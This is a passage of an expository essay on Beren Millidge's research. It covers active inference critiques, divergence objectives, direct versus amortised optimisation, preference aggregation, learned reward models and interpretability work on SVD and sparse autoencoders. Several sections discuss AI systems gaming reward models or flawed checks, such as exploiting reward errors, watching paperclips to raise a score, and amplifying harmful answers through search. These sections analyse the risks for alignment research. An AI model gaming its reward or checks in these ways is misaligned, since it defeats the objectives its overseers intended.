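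Another approach is to build in expected free energy from the start. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) makes the agent plan by giving it a prior belief that it will follow paths with low expected free energy. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) gives the agent separate models of what will happen and of what it prefers. The agent predicts the consequences of each sequence of actions, scores each sequence by expected free energy and takes the most probable next action. Keeping the two models separate avoids some of the confusion between beliefs and goals. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley had recommended a similar separation for their own replacement.

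The most direct answer to the 2020 critique is from Nuijten and colleagues. They start with ordinary variational free energy and add what they call epistemic priors to the generative model. One of these priors favours plans that leave many future states open. Another favours states that produce clear observations, and a third favours observations that teach the agent about the fixed parameters of its model. With these priors in place, they prove that

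$$F = \mathbb{E}[G(\pi)] + \text{complexity} + \text{constant}$$

where complexity is the cost of moving the agent's beliefs away from its original model. Planning then uses the same kind of optimisation as perception, so a researcher can apply standard inference software instead of a special search procedure. In their experiments, the priors produced information-seeking behaviour. When actions had uncertain results, the method also did better than planners that fix a whole sequence of actions in advance, because it could choose each action according to the state the agent had reached.

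The proof shows that one *can* express planning by expected free energy as the minimisation of variational free energy, but not that an agent obeying the free energy principle *must* plan this way, because the result depends on priors that the researchers chose in order to get it. These priors are unusual because they depend on the beliefs that inference is supposed to produce, whereas a prior normally states what an agent believes before inference. An agent with different priors would still minimise variational free energy but might not explore. The original criticism therefore mostly stands, although the bonus for exploration is now an explicit part of the model that people can examine.

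### Evidence and divergence objectives

After showing where the exploration bonus did not come from, Millidge looked for an objective that would produce one without anyone adding it by hand. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) starts with an agent that has a desired distribution over outcomes, $\tilde p(o)$, and distinguishes two ways the agent could use that distribution.

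An evidence objective tells the agent to maximise the average log-probability of what happens, as judged by the desired distribution:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p(o|a)}[\ln \tilde p(o)]$$

This is ordinary utility maximisation, with $\ln \tilde p(o)$ as the utility. A divergence objective tells the agent to make the distribution of outcomes match the desired one:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \mathrm{KL}[p(o|a)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)]$$

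Minimising the divergence is the same as maximising the evidence objective plus the entropy of the outcomes, which measures how spread out they are. An agent with a divergence objective therefore pursues its goals while keeping the range of outcomes broad, which an agent with an evidence objective has no reason to do.

Suppose an agent's desired distribution gives one outcome a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. Always producing the first outcome scores ln 0.7, or −0.357, on the evidence objective. Producing the outcomes in the desired proportions scores 0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3, or −0.611, which is worse. The order reverses on the divergence objective, where always producing the first outcome gives a divergence of 0.357 and matching the proportions gives zero.

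Millidge and colleagues showed the same effect in a simulation whose desired distribution had two peaks. The predicted outcomes collapsed into a very narrow spike at the desired distribution's highest point under the evidence objective, but covered both peaks almost perfectly under the divergence objective. If the desired distribution has only one sharp peak, the two objectives give the same result.

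The entropy of observations consists of the information they carry about hidden states, plus noise. An agent can therefore keep its observations varied by seeking information. The authors conclude that information-seeking exploration arises naturally from divergence objectives and not from evidence objectives.

This conclusion needs a qualification because the divergence depends only on how often each outcome occurs, not on whether the agent learns anything from it. The agent in the example could toss a weighted coin that lands on the first outcome 70% of the time. Or it could check which of two hidden facts holds, where one is 70% likely and produces the first outcome, and the other is 30% likely and produces the second. The agent learns something only from the second plan, but both have a divergence of zero.

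Expected free energy does separate them. *A Concise Mathematical Description* sets out the second way of writing it, as the divergence objective plus ambiguity, which is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. For example, all the uncertainty about the outcome of a coin toss is ambiguity.

| Plan | Evidence objective (higher is better) | Divergence objective (lower is better) | Expected free energy (lower is better) |
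|---|---|---|---|
| Always produce the first outcome | −0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Toss a 70/30 coin | −0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| Check a hidden fact with 70/30 odds | −0.611 | 0 | 0 |

Expected free energy may be the better objective for an agent meant to learn, even if its derivation is weak. The divergence objective alone explains why an agent might tolerate variety, but the agent prefers information to noise only when the objective also penalizes ambiguity.

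Millidge and colleagues also suggested that divergence objectives could explain probability matching, which psychologists often treat as irrational. If one option is rewarded 90% of the time and another 10%, the best policy in a stable environment is always to choose the first. People often choose the second about 10% of the time. An agent with a divergence objective might do the same, and the extra exploration could help if the odds changed. This explanation works only if people's desired distribution over the options matches how often each is rewarded. Millidge and colleagues report no new experiment showing that it does, and they call for more empirical research. Some psychologists have instead explained the behaviour as a search for patterns in a random sequence.

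### Softer optimisation and language models

Millidge thinks the distinction is useful for alignment, especially for the worry that a system will pursue a slightly misspecified goal to an extreme. He argues that such failures come from leaving out uncertainty about the goal, and that methods for "soft" optimisation, which stop short of the maximum, are easiest to express as divergence objectives. The entropy of the desired distribution controls how soft the optimisation is. If the distribution is broad, many outcomes are acceptable, and the objective does not reward forcing the world into one of them.

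The training of language models offers a way to test this. A common method gives a reward *r(y)* to each answer *y* and adds a penalty if the trained model, *q*, moves too far from the original model, *p₀*:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_q[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}[q(y)\,\|\,p_0(y)]$$

A little algebra shows that this is the same as minimising the divergence between *q* and a target distribution:

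$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

So KL-penalised training is a divergence objective over answers, and it behaves as Millidge would predict. The model keeps some of its original variety, whereas without the penalty the best policy is to give the highest-scoring answer every time.

How much variety it keeps depends heavily on *β*. Suppose the original model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, and the reward for B is one point higher. The ideal trained model then gives B 54% of the time with *β* = 1 and 99.99% of the time with *β* = 0.1. If the extra point was a mistake, the model with *β* = 0.1 has exploited it almost completely while still minimising a divergence, so that objective offers little protection when the target comes from a faulty reward. Getting Millidge's benefit requires making the target broad in the right places, which means knowing roughly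 where the reward is unreliable.

The example also does not fit neatly into his classification. The training formula has the same two parts as control as inference, a reward and a penalty for moving away from a prior over actions, and Millidge, Seth and Buckley classify control as inference under evidence objectives. The two kinds of objective are hard to tell apart here because a language model's answer is both its action and the outcome that gets the reward. The distinction matters more for a robot, because acting a bit randomly is different from bringing about a varied set of outcomes. KL-penalised training therefore supports the claim that divergences are a natural way to describe soft optimisation, but it provides little evidence about agents that act in the world and have to find out about hidden states.

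### Whether the free energy principle covers living things

The last line of criticism concerned the physics beneath active inference. The free energy principle is supposed to apply to anything that stays separate from its surroundings. Proponents describe this separation with a Markov blanket, a set of variables between the inside and the outside of a system, as a membrane is for a cell. Anyone who knew the state of the blanket would learn nothing more about the outside by looking at the inside. According to the principle, if a system has a blanket and meets some further conditions, its inside behaves as if it were inferring what is outside.

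In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021) asked how often those conditions hold. They studied the simplest systems that could qualify, in which each variable responds weakly and in proportion to the others, and random noise affects them all. These systems can be solved by hand, at least approximately, so the researchers could check each step of the argument.

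The first problem was in Friston's earlier account, which suggested that a blanket arises whenever the inside and the outside affect each other only through senses and actions. Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai had already published counterexamples in the journal *Entropy*, and Aguilera and colleagues credit them with identifying the problem. The senses and actions form a loop, and influences that travel round it over time can leave the inside and the outside correlated even when one knows the current state of the senses and actions.

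Aguilera and colleagues calculated the size of this leftover correlation. It is negligible when the influences are very weak. At the next level of precision, it depends on whether the same sensory or active variable affects both the inside and the outside. It vanishes in some special arrangements, such as a loop in which influence runs in only one direction, but for most combinations of parameters the blanket is only approximate.

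A stricter condition is that circulating motion must not cross between the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. Physicists divide the movement of such a system into a part that moves towards more probable states and a part that circulates, like water going round a plughole. In these linear systems, keeping the circulation from crossing requires the influences between neighbouring parts to be symmetric. The environment would have to affect a sense organ exactly as much as the sense organ affects the environment, but a mountain clearly affects an eye looking at it more than the eye affects the mountain. The condition also rules out some direct connections altogether, including any direct effect of the active variables on the environment. Living things depend on such asymmetries, so the condition excludes many of the systems that the principle was meant to describe.

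Aguilera and colleagues considered their objection to the final step the most important. The derivation shows that the average flow of a system, given the state of its blanket, points towards lower free energy. Proponents then describe the system's most probable state as moving that way. But the average of many rates of change is not the same as the rate of change of the average, because the first ignores how each system reached its present state. When influences in these systems are weak, the two agree only if there is no noise and the agent senses its environment without affecting it. In simulations, they diverged even when the noise was tiny. In one example, the average flow pointed away from a resting point while the real system spiralled in towards it.

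Proponents had already begun to retreat to the weaker claim that systems perform inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population of animals maximises fitness on average. That may be true, but it is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do next, because that depends on the animal's own history.

Researchers inside the field responded amicably. Friston, Da Costa and Parr commented on the manuscript, and researchers conceded a good deal in their replies. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel accept that the results are accurate and welcome the clearer reading of the average flow. They object that the critics misinterpret the relation between surprisal and variational free energy, especially where each reaches its minimum, and conclude that the results do not undermine the principle. The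 acknowledgements of another reply, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), credit Aguilera with spotting a technical error in an earlier version.

A more general defence is that the principle only describes "things" that meet a certain definition, and was never a claim about how many systems do. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) calls it "(almost) tautological" and compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not tell anyone how to throw a ball but supplies what they need to simulate the throw. This defence protects the mathematics but makes Aguilera and colleagues' question more important, because if very few organisms meet the definition, the principle can be true and still explain little about life.

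The critique covers only linear systems with weak influences. The authors expect stronger or more complicated interactions to make the problems worse, but they leave this for future work and mention a study of chaotic oscillators that suggests the opposite. LessWrong's wiki entry also lists newer versions of the theory that drop the assumption of a steady state or of a fixed blanket, so the 2021 results do not automatically apply to them.

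Researchers can still build active inference agents despite these problems. Aguilera and colleagues point out that predictive coding and active inference do not depend entirely on the physics, though they get much of their "intellectual and rhetorical support" from it. Without that support, active inference has to be justified as engineering or as an account of the brain. Millidge had found that it had no practical advantage over reinforcement learning with an added exploration bonus. As for the brain, he and his co-authors wrote in 2020 that "considerable empirical evidence" supported the theory, but he now considers that evidence quite weak. He expects more progress from working out the brain's algorithms first and then asking whether they are Bayesian.

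## Which ideas did Beren Millidge bring into alignment research?

Millidge's distinction between two ways of doing Bayesian inference is the idea of his that alignment researchers most clearly took up. It owes little to the free energy principle. He used it in 2020 to classify reinforcement learning algorithms, and in his first months at Conjecture he based an argument about AI risk on it. He also wrote about uncertain goals, combining people's preferences, and where empathy and human values come from.

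### Searching for an answer and learning to give one

There are two common ways to find the belief that minimises variational free energy. Iterative inference starts with a guess about the observation at hand and improves it until *F* stops falling. Amortised inference trains a function, usually a neural network, on many observations and then gets each new belief from the function in one step:

$$\text{iterative:}\quad q^*_o = \arg\min_q F(q,o)$$

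$$\text{amortised:}\quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{o\sim D}\,F(f_\phi(o),o)$$

Here $f_\phi$ is a network with weights *φ* that turns an observation into a belief, and *D* is the training dataset. Training takes a lot of computation, but this is spread over every later use, which is why the method is called "amortised", a term from accounting. Millidge notes in his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), that the answers are generally worse than those from iterative inference. This is because the same weights have to serve every observation.

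In the earlier tea example, an agent that feels no warmth should be 50% confident that its hand is holding the cup. Both methods can find this answer. Suppose the agent then learns that its hand is usually empty, so the prior falls from 90% to 10%. Iterative inference uses the new prior and gives 1%. The network learned only the answers that the old model gave, so it keeps giving 50% until someone retrains it.

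Control as inference treats choosing an action as an inference problem, so the distinction between iterative and amortised inference also applies to reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020), Millidge, Seth and colleagues combined this distinction with a second one, between methods that produce a whole sequence of actions and methods that choose one action at a time.

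| | Iterative | Amortised |
|---|---|---|
| Plans (a sequence of actions) | Planners that simulate and compare possible futures | Almost unexplored |
| Policies (one action at a time) | Control methods that fit a policy to the current state | Q-learning and policy gradients, the usual "model-free" methods |

They wanted to find gaps where new algorithms might be, and suggested combining the two kinds of inference. *Control as Hybrid Inference* (2020), a workshop paper by the same four people, developed this idea. Millidge also lists a later paper that combines the two kinds in a model of perception. The classification paper is about efficiency and algorithm design, and contains no argument about AI safety.

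### From chess engines to language models

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Millidge renames iterative inference "direct optimisation" and asks what the distinction between direct and amortised optimisation means for alignment. In each new situation, a direct optimiser searches for the option that scores best on some objective. An amortised optimiser instead acts on what it has learned from past solutions.

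A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking four moves ahead, two by each side, means considering about 1.5 million sequences, and looking six ahead means 1.8 billion. A chess engine that relies on search needs only the rules, a way to score positions and a lot of computing power. A network trained to play without search picks a move immediately, using the same amount of computation each time, but training it may take millions of games.

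Suppose a programmer now mistakenly makes the score reward capturing pieces instead of winning. The search engine starts trying to capture pieces on its next move, and more computing power makes it better at this. The network plays as before because it doesn't use the score to choose moves. The mistake can affect it only through further training.

Older arguments about AI risk are usually based on the assumption that an AI chooses its actions by searching through possible plans. The standard example is AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that picks the plan with the highest expected reward. Given enough computation, such an agent may do something completely unlike its past behaviour, so its safety depends almost entirely on whether its objective is right.

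A language model is more like the network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts the next piece of text in a huge dataset. When someone uses the model, each prediction takes one pass through a fixed number of layers. Millidge concludes that the optimisation happened during training, and that the model in use is generalising from what it learned.

With more computation, a language model should become a better imitator rather than a more extreme maximiser, because an ideal language model reproduces the probabilities in its training data. An ideal direct optimiser would instead find the best solution to its problem, whatever that is. If dangerous behaviour is very improbable given the data, a better language model should produce less of it, and the main risk is that the model generalises badly to unfamiliar situations. Alignment researchers then have to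 think about the dataset as well as the objective.

By the same reasoning, Millidge argues that asking a future GPT model for a textbook from 2100 that explains how to solve alignment can't work even in theory, though some people had hoped to do this. The training data contains no such textbook, only people's speculation about what one might contain, and a better model would imitate that speculation more accurately.

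Millidge thought AI would most likely become a mostly amortised hybrid rather than stay purely amortised, though he said he was highly uncertain. This was partly because people seem to work that way, acting on habit in familiar situations and planning when a problem is new and important enough.

### How alignment researchers responded

Several commenters worried that an amortised system might contain a direct optimiser. If searching is the best way to predict some kind of text, training could produce a network that searches internally, which alignment researchers call a mesa-optimiser. Millidge writes in a postscript that he thinks this would be difficult within a single pass, because the network has no loops and can't easily branch as a search tree does. One commenter replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs. Another said that a network could look as if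 it were pursuing a goal while only following learned rules of thumb. Both points are reasonable, and together they mean that watching a model's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it contains a direct optimiser.

Another comment turned out to be more relevant to today's systems. Someone training an agent by reinforcement learning would use extra computation to let the agent gather more experience, not only to fit a fixed dataset. That experience would eventually include the solutions that a direct optimiser would have found. The amortised agent would then learn those solutions unless someone removed them from the data, which might be as hard as restricting the direct optimiser's search.

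Millidge's distinction between direct and amortised optimisation spread beyond active inference. In April 2023, a forum writer summarised his post in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"* and called it the most important post they had read that year, though they preferred a spectrum to two categories. *Orthogonality is expensive*, another forum post from that month, discusses his related argument that keeping an agent's goals separate from its planning takes a lot of computation. Later posts that link to Millidge's original post include an October 2024 essay on wisdom and a March 2025 essay on knowledge and reasoning.

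Part of the appeal was that Millidge had named a distinction people were already thinking about. One commenter had written about "deliberation and reaction", another used a spectrum from "optimizer" to "controller", and a third wondered why they hadn't compared the post with an older one called *Selection vs Control*. These responses are good evidence that the distinction helped people argue more clearly, but they are all forum discussions, so they don't show that anyone built or tested an AI system differently.

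### Does reasoning at length bring back the older worry?

In September 2024, nearly two years after Millidge's post, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in text before answering. Observers disagreed about whether to call this search. *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, described o1 as "doing an online search for the user". A later Interconnects post, *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, argued that scores can rise with the computation spent on each question even without an explicit search procedure. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), which proposes a way to reproduce o1, still treats search as one of four main components, along with the starting model, the reward and learning.

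A model can pick up habits that resemble search without anyone programming a search algorithm. According to *o1 a technical primer*, training on problems with checkable answers leads models to write things like "wait, let me check my work". Training reinforces this habit because it leads to more correct answers. For programming problems, the answers can be checked with tests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, describes a simple version in which the reward is 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise.

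A language model's tendency to check its work is amortised, but when it tries an approach, detects a mistake and starts again, it is doing some direct optimisation in its own text. Millidge had partly anticipated this in a footnote, where he described step-by-step reasoning in language models as "a very basic direct optimization or planning capability".

Reinforcement learning also weakens Millidge's argument that a better model is just a better imitator. After this training, a model's behaviour depends on whatever was rewarded, which may include tricks that exploited flaws in the checking.

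His argument about the textbook from 2100 doesn't apply to these systems either, because it was about pure prediction. Training on checkable answers rewards a correct solution whether or not the original training text contained one, and the model can try several approaches before it answers. Slides from Stanford CS224R (2026), a course on reinforcement learning, suggest that developers could still greatly increase the computation used for each answer. Alignment may still be harder than mathematics in this respect, because a computer can check a proof, but there is no comparable check for a textbook on alignment.

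Search can add much more danger when its results go back into training. Suppose a model gives a certain harmful answer once in a billion attempts, and a faulty scoring rule rates that answer very highly. If a program collects 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it will pick the harmful answer at most about once in a million runs, because the model has to generate it first. But if developers train the model to imitate the winning answers and repeat the process, each round can multiply the probability of the harmful answer by up to 1,000, so after three rounds the model could be giving it most of the time.

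Millidge gives AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as an example of the same kind of mixture. Its networks guide the search and learn from its results. In a later comment, Millidge writes that AI systems will ultimately develop in this direction, and that this is "where most of the danger lies", compared with simply scaling up generative models.

So added search brings back part of the older worry, especially when a system searches against a flawed score and then learns from the results. But AIXI searches possible futures of the whole world for a fixed goal, while a reasoning model explores lines of text in ways it learned during training. The distinction between direct and amortised optimisation is still useful, but "mostly amortised" no longer fully describes the leading language models.

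### Being uncertain about the goal

Search is less dangerous if the system accounts for uncertainty about its objective. Millidge's view is that extreme failures come from ignoring this uncertainty. He connected this view with divergence objectives, but it also works in terms of ordinary expected utility. Suppose an AI is choosing between a drastic plan and a cautious one. The drastic plan is worth 100 if the AI's main theory of what people want is correct, but −20,000 if a rival theory is correct. The cautious plan is worth 50 in both cases.

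| Probability of the rival theory | Expected value of the drastic plan | Expected value of the cautious plan | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | Drastic |
| 0.1% | 79.9 | 50 | Drastic |
| 1% | −101 | 50 | Cautious |

To be careful, the AI needs to give the rival theory enough weight, but it doesn't need to believe it. Millidge proposes that the AI represent its uncertainty about both outcomes and utility and use that uncertainty to choose a conservative policy, which people could adjust over time.

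This assumes that the AI considers the true goal, or something close enough to it. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero even if people object, and the AI would have to explain their objections some other way. With enough data, it might become almost certain of the least bad wrong goal on its list, and it would then stop being cautious. The calculation also assumes that the two theories measure value in the same units. If the rival theory's −20,000 were −200, a 1% probability would not change the choice.

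Calibration is also difficult in practice. In a reply to a comment on his optimisation post, Millidge writes that deep learning is tractable because it throws away uncertainty and keeps only point predictions. An AI could learn a separate estimate of its uncertainty, but that estimate would also contain errors, and a powerful planner might find plans that the AI wrongly considers both good and safe. I think "sensible calibration" therefore restates the alignment problem more than it solves it.

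The argument comes from Millidge's Bayesian training, but alignment researchers didn't need active inference to think of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already argued that AI systems should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from their behaviour. Millidge mainly added the link to soft optimisation.

### Treating votes as evidence

An AI that serves many people also has to deal with their disagreements. Millidge (2023), in *Preference Aggregation as Bayesian Inference*, supposes that there is an optimal set of preferences, *U\**, and that people's votes, *V*, are noisy evidence about it:

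$$p(U^*\,|\,V) \propto p(V\,|\,U^*)\,p(U^*)$$

The likelihood, $p(V|U^*)$, is a model of how people would vote if $U^*$ were the optimum. The prior can protect rights by making preferences that violate them very improbable. One can also impose a right as a strict constraint by looking for the distribution closest to the posterior among those that respect the right. This is a variational problem of the sort Millidge had worked on in active inference. A decision rule then turns the posterior into an action, either by taking the most probable option or drawing one at random. Millidge likes the idea of random choice in politics, where a bill with 51 votes to 49 would pass 51% of the time.

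Suppose there are two options, and each voter independently picks the better one 60% of the time. If both options were equally likely to be better before the vote, and A beats B by 60 votes to 40, A is about 3,300 times as likely as B to be the better option. Under many simple models of voter error, the majority's choice is also more likely to be the better one. But if the voters form ten groups of ten, and everyone in a group copies its leader, there are only six independent votes against four, and A is 2.25 times as likely as B to be better. Millidge acknowledges that the independence assumption is generally false, and adds that existing voting systems implicitly rely on it.

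A bigger problem is the assumption that votes are evidence of a correct answer. This makes sense for a diagnosis, since doctors who disagree can't all be right, but someone who prefers quiet streets to cheap parking isn't making a mistake. Millidge suggests a more complicated model in which voters belong to groups with different values. That describes the disagreement better, but someone still has to decide how much each group counts. Bayesian inference makes that choice explicit but doesn't provide a basis for making it.

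It also doesn't remove the old puzzles of voting. If three voters rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes resolving or avoiding such problems as still a core concern of the field. A Bayesian model that treats all voters equally and all options equally would give each option a probability of one third, so the decision would depend on chance or a less neutral prior.

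Using Bayesian inference to combine preferences is also different from making the group itself a rational Bayesian agent. Dietrich (2021) proves in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* that, under a few mild conditions, a group can be such an agent only if it combines people's values linearly and their beliefs geometrically. The votes Millidge uses don't separate values from beliefs, because a vote for a policy reflects both what someone wants and what they expect the policy to do.

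Developers of language models already face a version of this problem when they train a reward model on people's comparisons between answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that if the data leaves out something that affected the comparisons, ordinary training implicitly combines the comparisons by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many alternatives it beats. In one example, the data omits the annotators' incomes, and the result is biased in favour of high-income applicants. The paper supports Millidge's point that every method of aggregation contains assumptions, whether or not anyone states them, but it isn't evidence that his proposal influenced anyone. There is little public sign that other alignment researchers developed the proposal.

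### Learned rewards, empathy and human values

Millidge's neuroscience-based posts start with the claim that an advanced AI will have to learn its goal. In *AGI will have learnt reward models*, Millidge (2022) imagines trying to program an AI to maximise paperclips. If its score depends on what it sees, it will look at paperclips instead of making more, because paperclips out of sight don't add to the score. If the score depends on its internal picture of the world, the programmer has to know in advance how a future AI will represent paperclips, and the goal may stop working when that representation changes.

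A learned reward model avoids this and lets people correct mistakes with new data. However, a planner will search for situations where the model overestimates the reward, since finding an error is often easier than doing the task. Millidge suggests that a planner exploiting such errors would act incoherently, which would limit how dangerous it could be. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, objected that an agent can pursue a broken goal coherently, for example by maximising the readings of its own sensors. I think the objection is right for at least some errors, so incoherence is not a dependable safeguard.

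Millidge thought errors in reward models could also do some good by producing empathy. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, he argues that the brain represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because separate concepts for oneself and everyone else would be wasteful. A reward model that has learned that the first is bad may therefore treat the second as bad too. If so, an AI that represented people much as it represented itself might come to care about them to some extent without anyone designing it to.

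Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies how the brain produces social instincts, disagreed in the comments and later in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024). He points out that a person who likes tofu may expect to like feta, which looks similar, until the first bite. In the same way, a child might briefly find it rewarding to see someone else get a hug. The expected reward doesn't arrive, so the child's brain learns to distinguish seeing a hug from getting one. Byrnes concludes that lasting empathy needs a specific evolved mechanism.

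Millidge replied that people do become less sensitive with experience, and that the brain probably has a mechanism for turning the initial signal into different social emotions. He thereby conceded much of Byrnes's point, leaving the more modest idea that overlapping representations give evolution, or an AI developer, something to build on. He also said that the effect was not a full solution and would probably break down under strong optimisation. Posts on social drives and reward design were still linking to Byrnes's rebuttal in late 2025, so Millidge's idea had some influence, though mainly as a position to argue against.

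In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge argues that people's values are mostly concepts learned through language and culture, only loosely connected to innate drives such as hunger. In his account, people don't maximise a utility function, and when their innate drives are satisfied, they use expectations from their model of the world as goals. If this is true, language models may already contain good representations of human values, and alignment training would only need to give those concepts priority. Most of the difficulty may lie in that step, because a model can understand a value without acting on it.

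Millidge also keeps some ideas from his earlier work in this post. He still suggests that the cortex might learn by predictive coding, and he describes the motor cortex as reducing the difference between a desired state and the actual one, much as in active inference. But he gives reinforcement learning the main role in choosing actions. He had also studied reinforcement learning at Oxford, where he and Bogacz modelled how animals quickly revalue different rewards as their needs change. He says many of the post's ideas were inspired by Byrnes and by shard theory, an alignment proposal that training produces many context-dependent drives instead of one overall goal.

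## Which research skills carried over into interpretability and model building?

Millidge also did technical research at Conjecture. Three interpretability studies from late 2022 address the same problem, that a network's individual neurons are often poor units for explaining what it computes. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction, which is a pattern across many neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference if only a few features are active at once.

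### Reading words from the weights

In *The singular value decompositions of transformer weight matrices are highly interpretable* (2022), Millidge and Sid Black looked for meaningful directions in a language model's weights without running the model on any text. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Millidge and Black used that matrix to translate the directions in the weights into words.

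They started by splitting a weight matrix *M* into simple parts with the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra:

$$M = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each part measures how much of the direction $v_i$ is in the input, multiplies this by a strength $s_i$, and adds that much of the direction $u_i$ to the output. Millidge and Black took the directions of the strongest parts, scored every token in the vocabulary against them, and read the highest-scoring tokens.

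In GPT-2 medium, a model with about 300 million parameters, many of these lists had an obvious theme. One component in a late layer had separate directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Random matrices produced no such themes.

The authors spent about six hours judging 960 directions by hand, counting a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its top tokens fitted together. Later layers had more interpretable directions than early ones. The authors then used GPT-3 to label directions in three sizes of GPT-2, and it assigned a theme to about 70–80% of them. However, GPT-3 tended to assign themes that weren't there, and its labels did not show the drop in interpretability among weaker directions that the authors had found by hand.

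Millidge and Black also tested whether the model used these directions. Deleting the fire direction made the model less likely to output "fire" where that word fit the sentence, and deleting an ice direction had the opposite effect. But a single deletion rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many layers do similar work.

A commenter pointed out that an old information retrieval technique, applying SVD to a table of word counts for each document, also gives readable themes. The themes alone are therefore weak evidence about how a model processes language, and the deletions are better.

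Researchers still use the approach. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, from 2026, presents it as an alternative that takes much less compute than training a second network to interpret the first, though its experiments again use GPT-2 models. *Beyond Components* uses singular directions to separate several computations within one part of a transformer. *Small Singular Values Matter* complicates the original method by reporting learned structure in the weakest directions as well as the strongest.

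### Sparse autoencoders

SVD can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, so it can't separate all the features if there are more features than dimensions, as in superposition. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) tried sparse autoencoders, which don't have this limit, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

They first tested it on synthetic data, where they knew the right answer. They chose 512 random directions in a 256-dimensional space and made each example by adding together about five of them in varying amounts. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The task was to recover the 512 directions from the examples alone.

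A sparse autoencoder turns each example *y* into a list of feature strengths *c*, then rebuilds the example from a learned dictionary of directions, *D*:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wy+b), \qquad \text{minimise}\quad \|y-Dc\|^2 + \alpha\|c\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the objective penalises errors in the rebuilt example. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features. The coefficient *α* controls the trade-off. The autoencoder uses too many features at once if *α* is too low, and too few if *α* is too high.

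To measure recovery, the authors found the closest learned direction to each true one and averaged the similarities:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{512}\sum_{i=1}^{512}\max_j \cos(f_i,d_j)$$

Here $f_i$ is a true feature and $d_j$ a learned one. A perfect "mean max cosine similarity" is 1, while 512 random directions would score about 0.2. Recovery was almost complete when *α* was between about 0.03 and 0.3, and it stayed high for dictionaries up to eight times the necessary size. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well using the wrong features.

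The results on a real language model with 31 million parameters were much weaker. Nobody knew the model's true features, so the authors relied on indirect signs, such as whether dictionaries of different sizes contained the same directions, and they mostly didn't. The authors tentatively suggested that the model might have over 100,000 features in 256 dimensions. Sharkey later regretted publishing that number and strongly suspected that the autoencoders had needed more training.

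In early 2023 the three tried again with a tiny model, and the results looked more like those from the synthetic data. *Minor sparse coding update* describes 31 of the features they found. Some were clear, such as those for Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr" and "Dr", but they marked six as polysemantic or possibly so.

Other researchers soon replicated the synthetic result. Sharkey then supervised a larger study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), on which Millidge is not an author. Anthropic published its own work on the method in 2023. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders on models with billions of parameters, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

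Sparse autoencoders also have serious problems. The penalty on feature strengths makes the autoencoder underestimate them. For example, if the right strength is 2 and the loss is the squared error plus the strength, the loss is lowest at 1.5. Newer versions avoid this by using learned thresholds or limiting the number of active features. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features, features that never activate, and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random numbers.

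*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviews 138 studies and reports that even recovery on synthetic data can be fragile. In one experiment, recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when the autoencoder could use 50 features per example instead of 20. In a test of steering which language a model writes in, sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, while a simpler method that used the model's activations directly scored 84.5. The two methods acted on different layers, so the autoencoder may not explain the whole gap.

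*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises a more basic worry by reporting similar quality scores for trained models and for models with random weights. A good score doesn't prove that an autoencoder has found something the model learned. Sparse autoencoders are still useful for exploring a model, but researchers can't assume that the model computes with the features an autoencoder finds.

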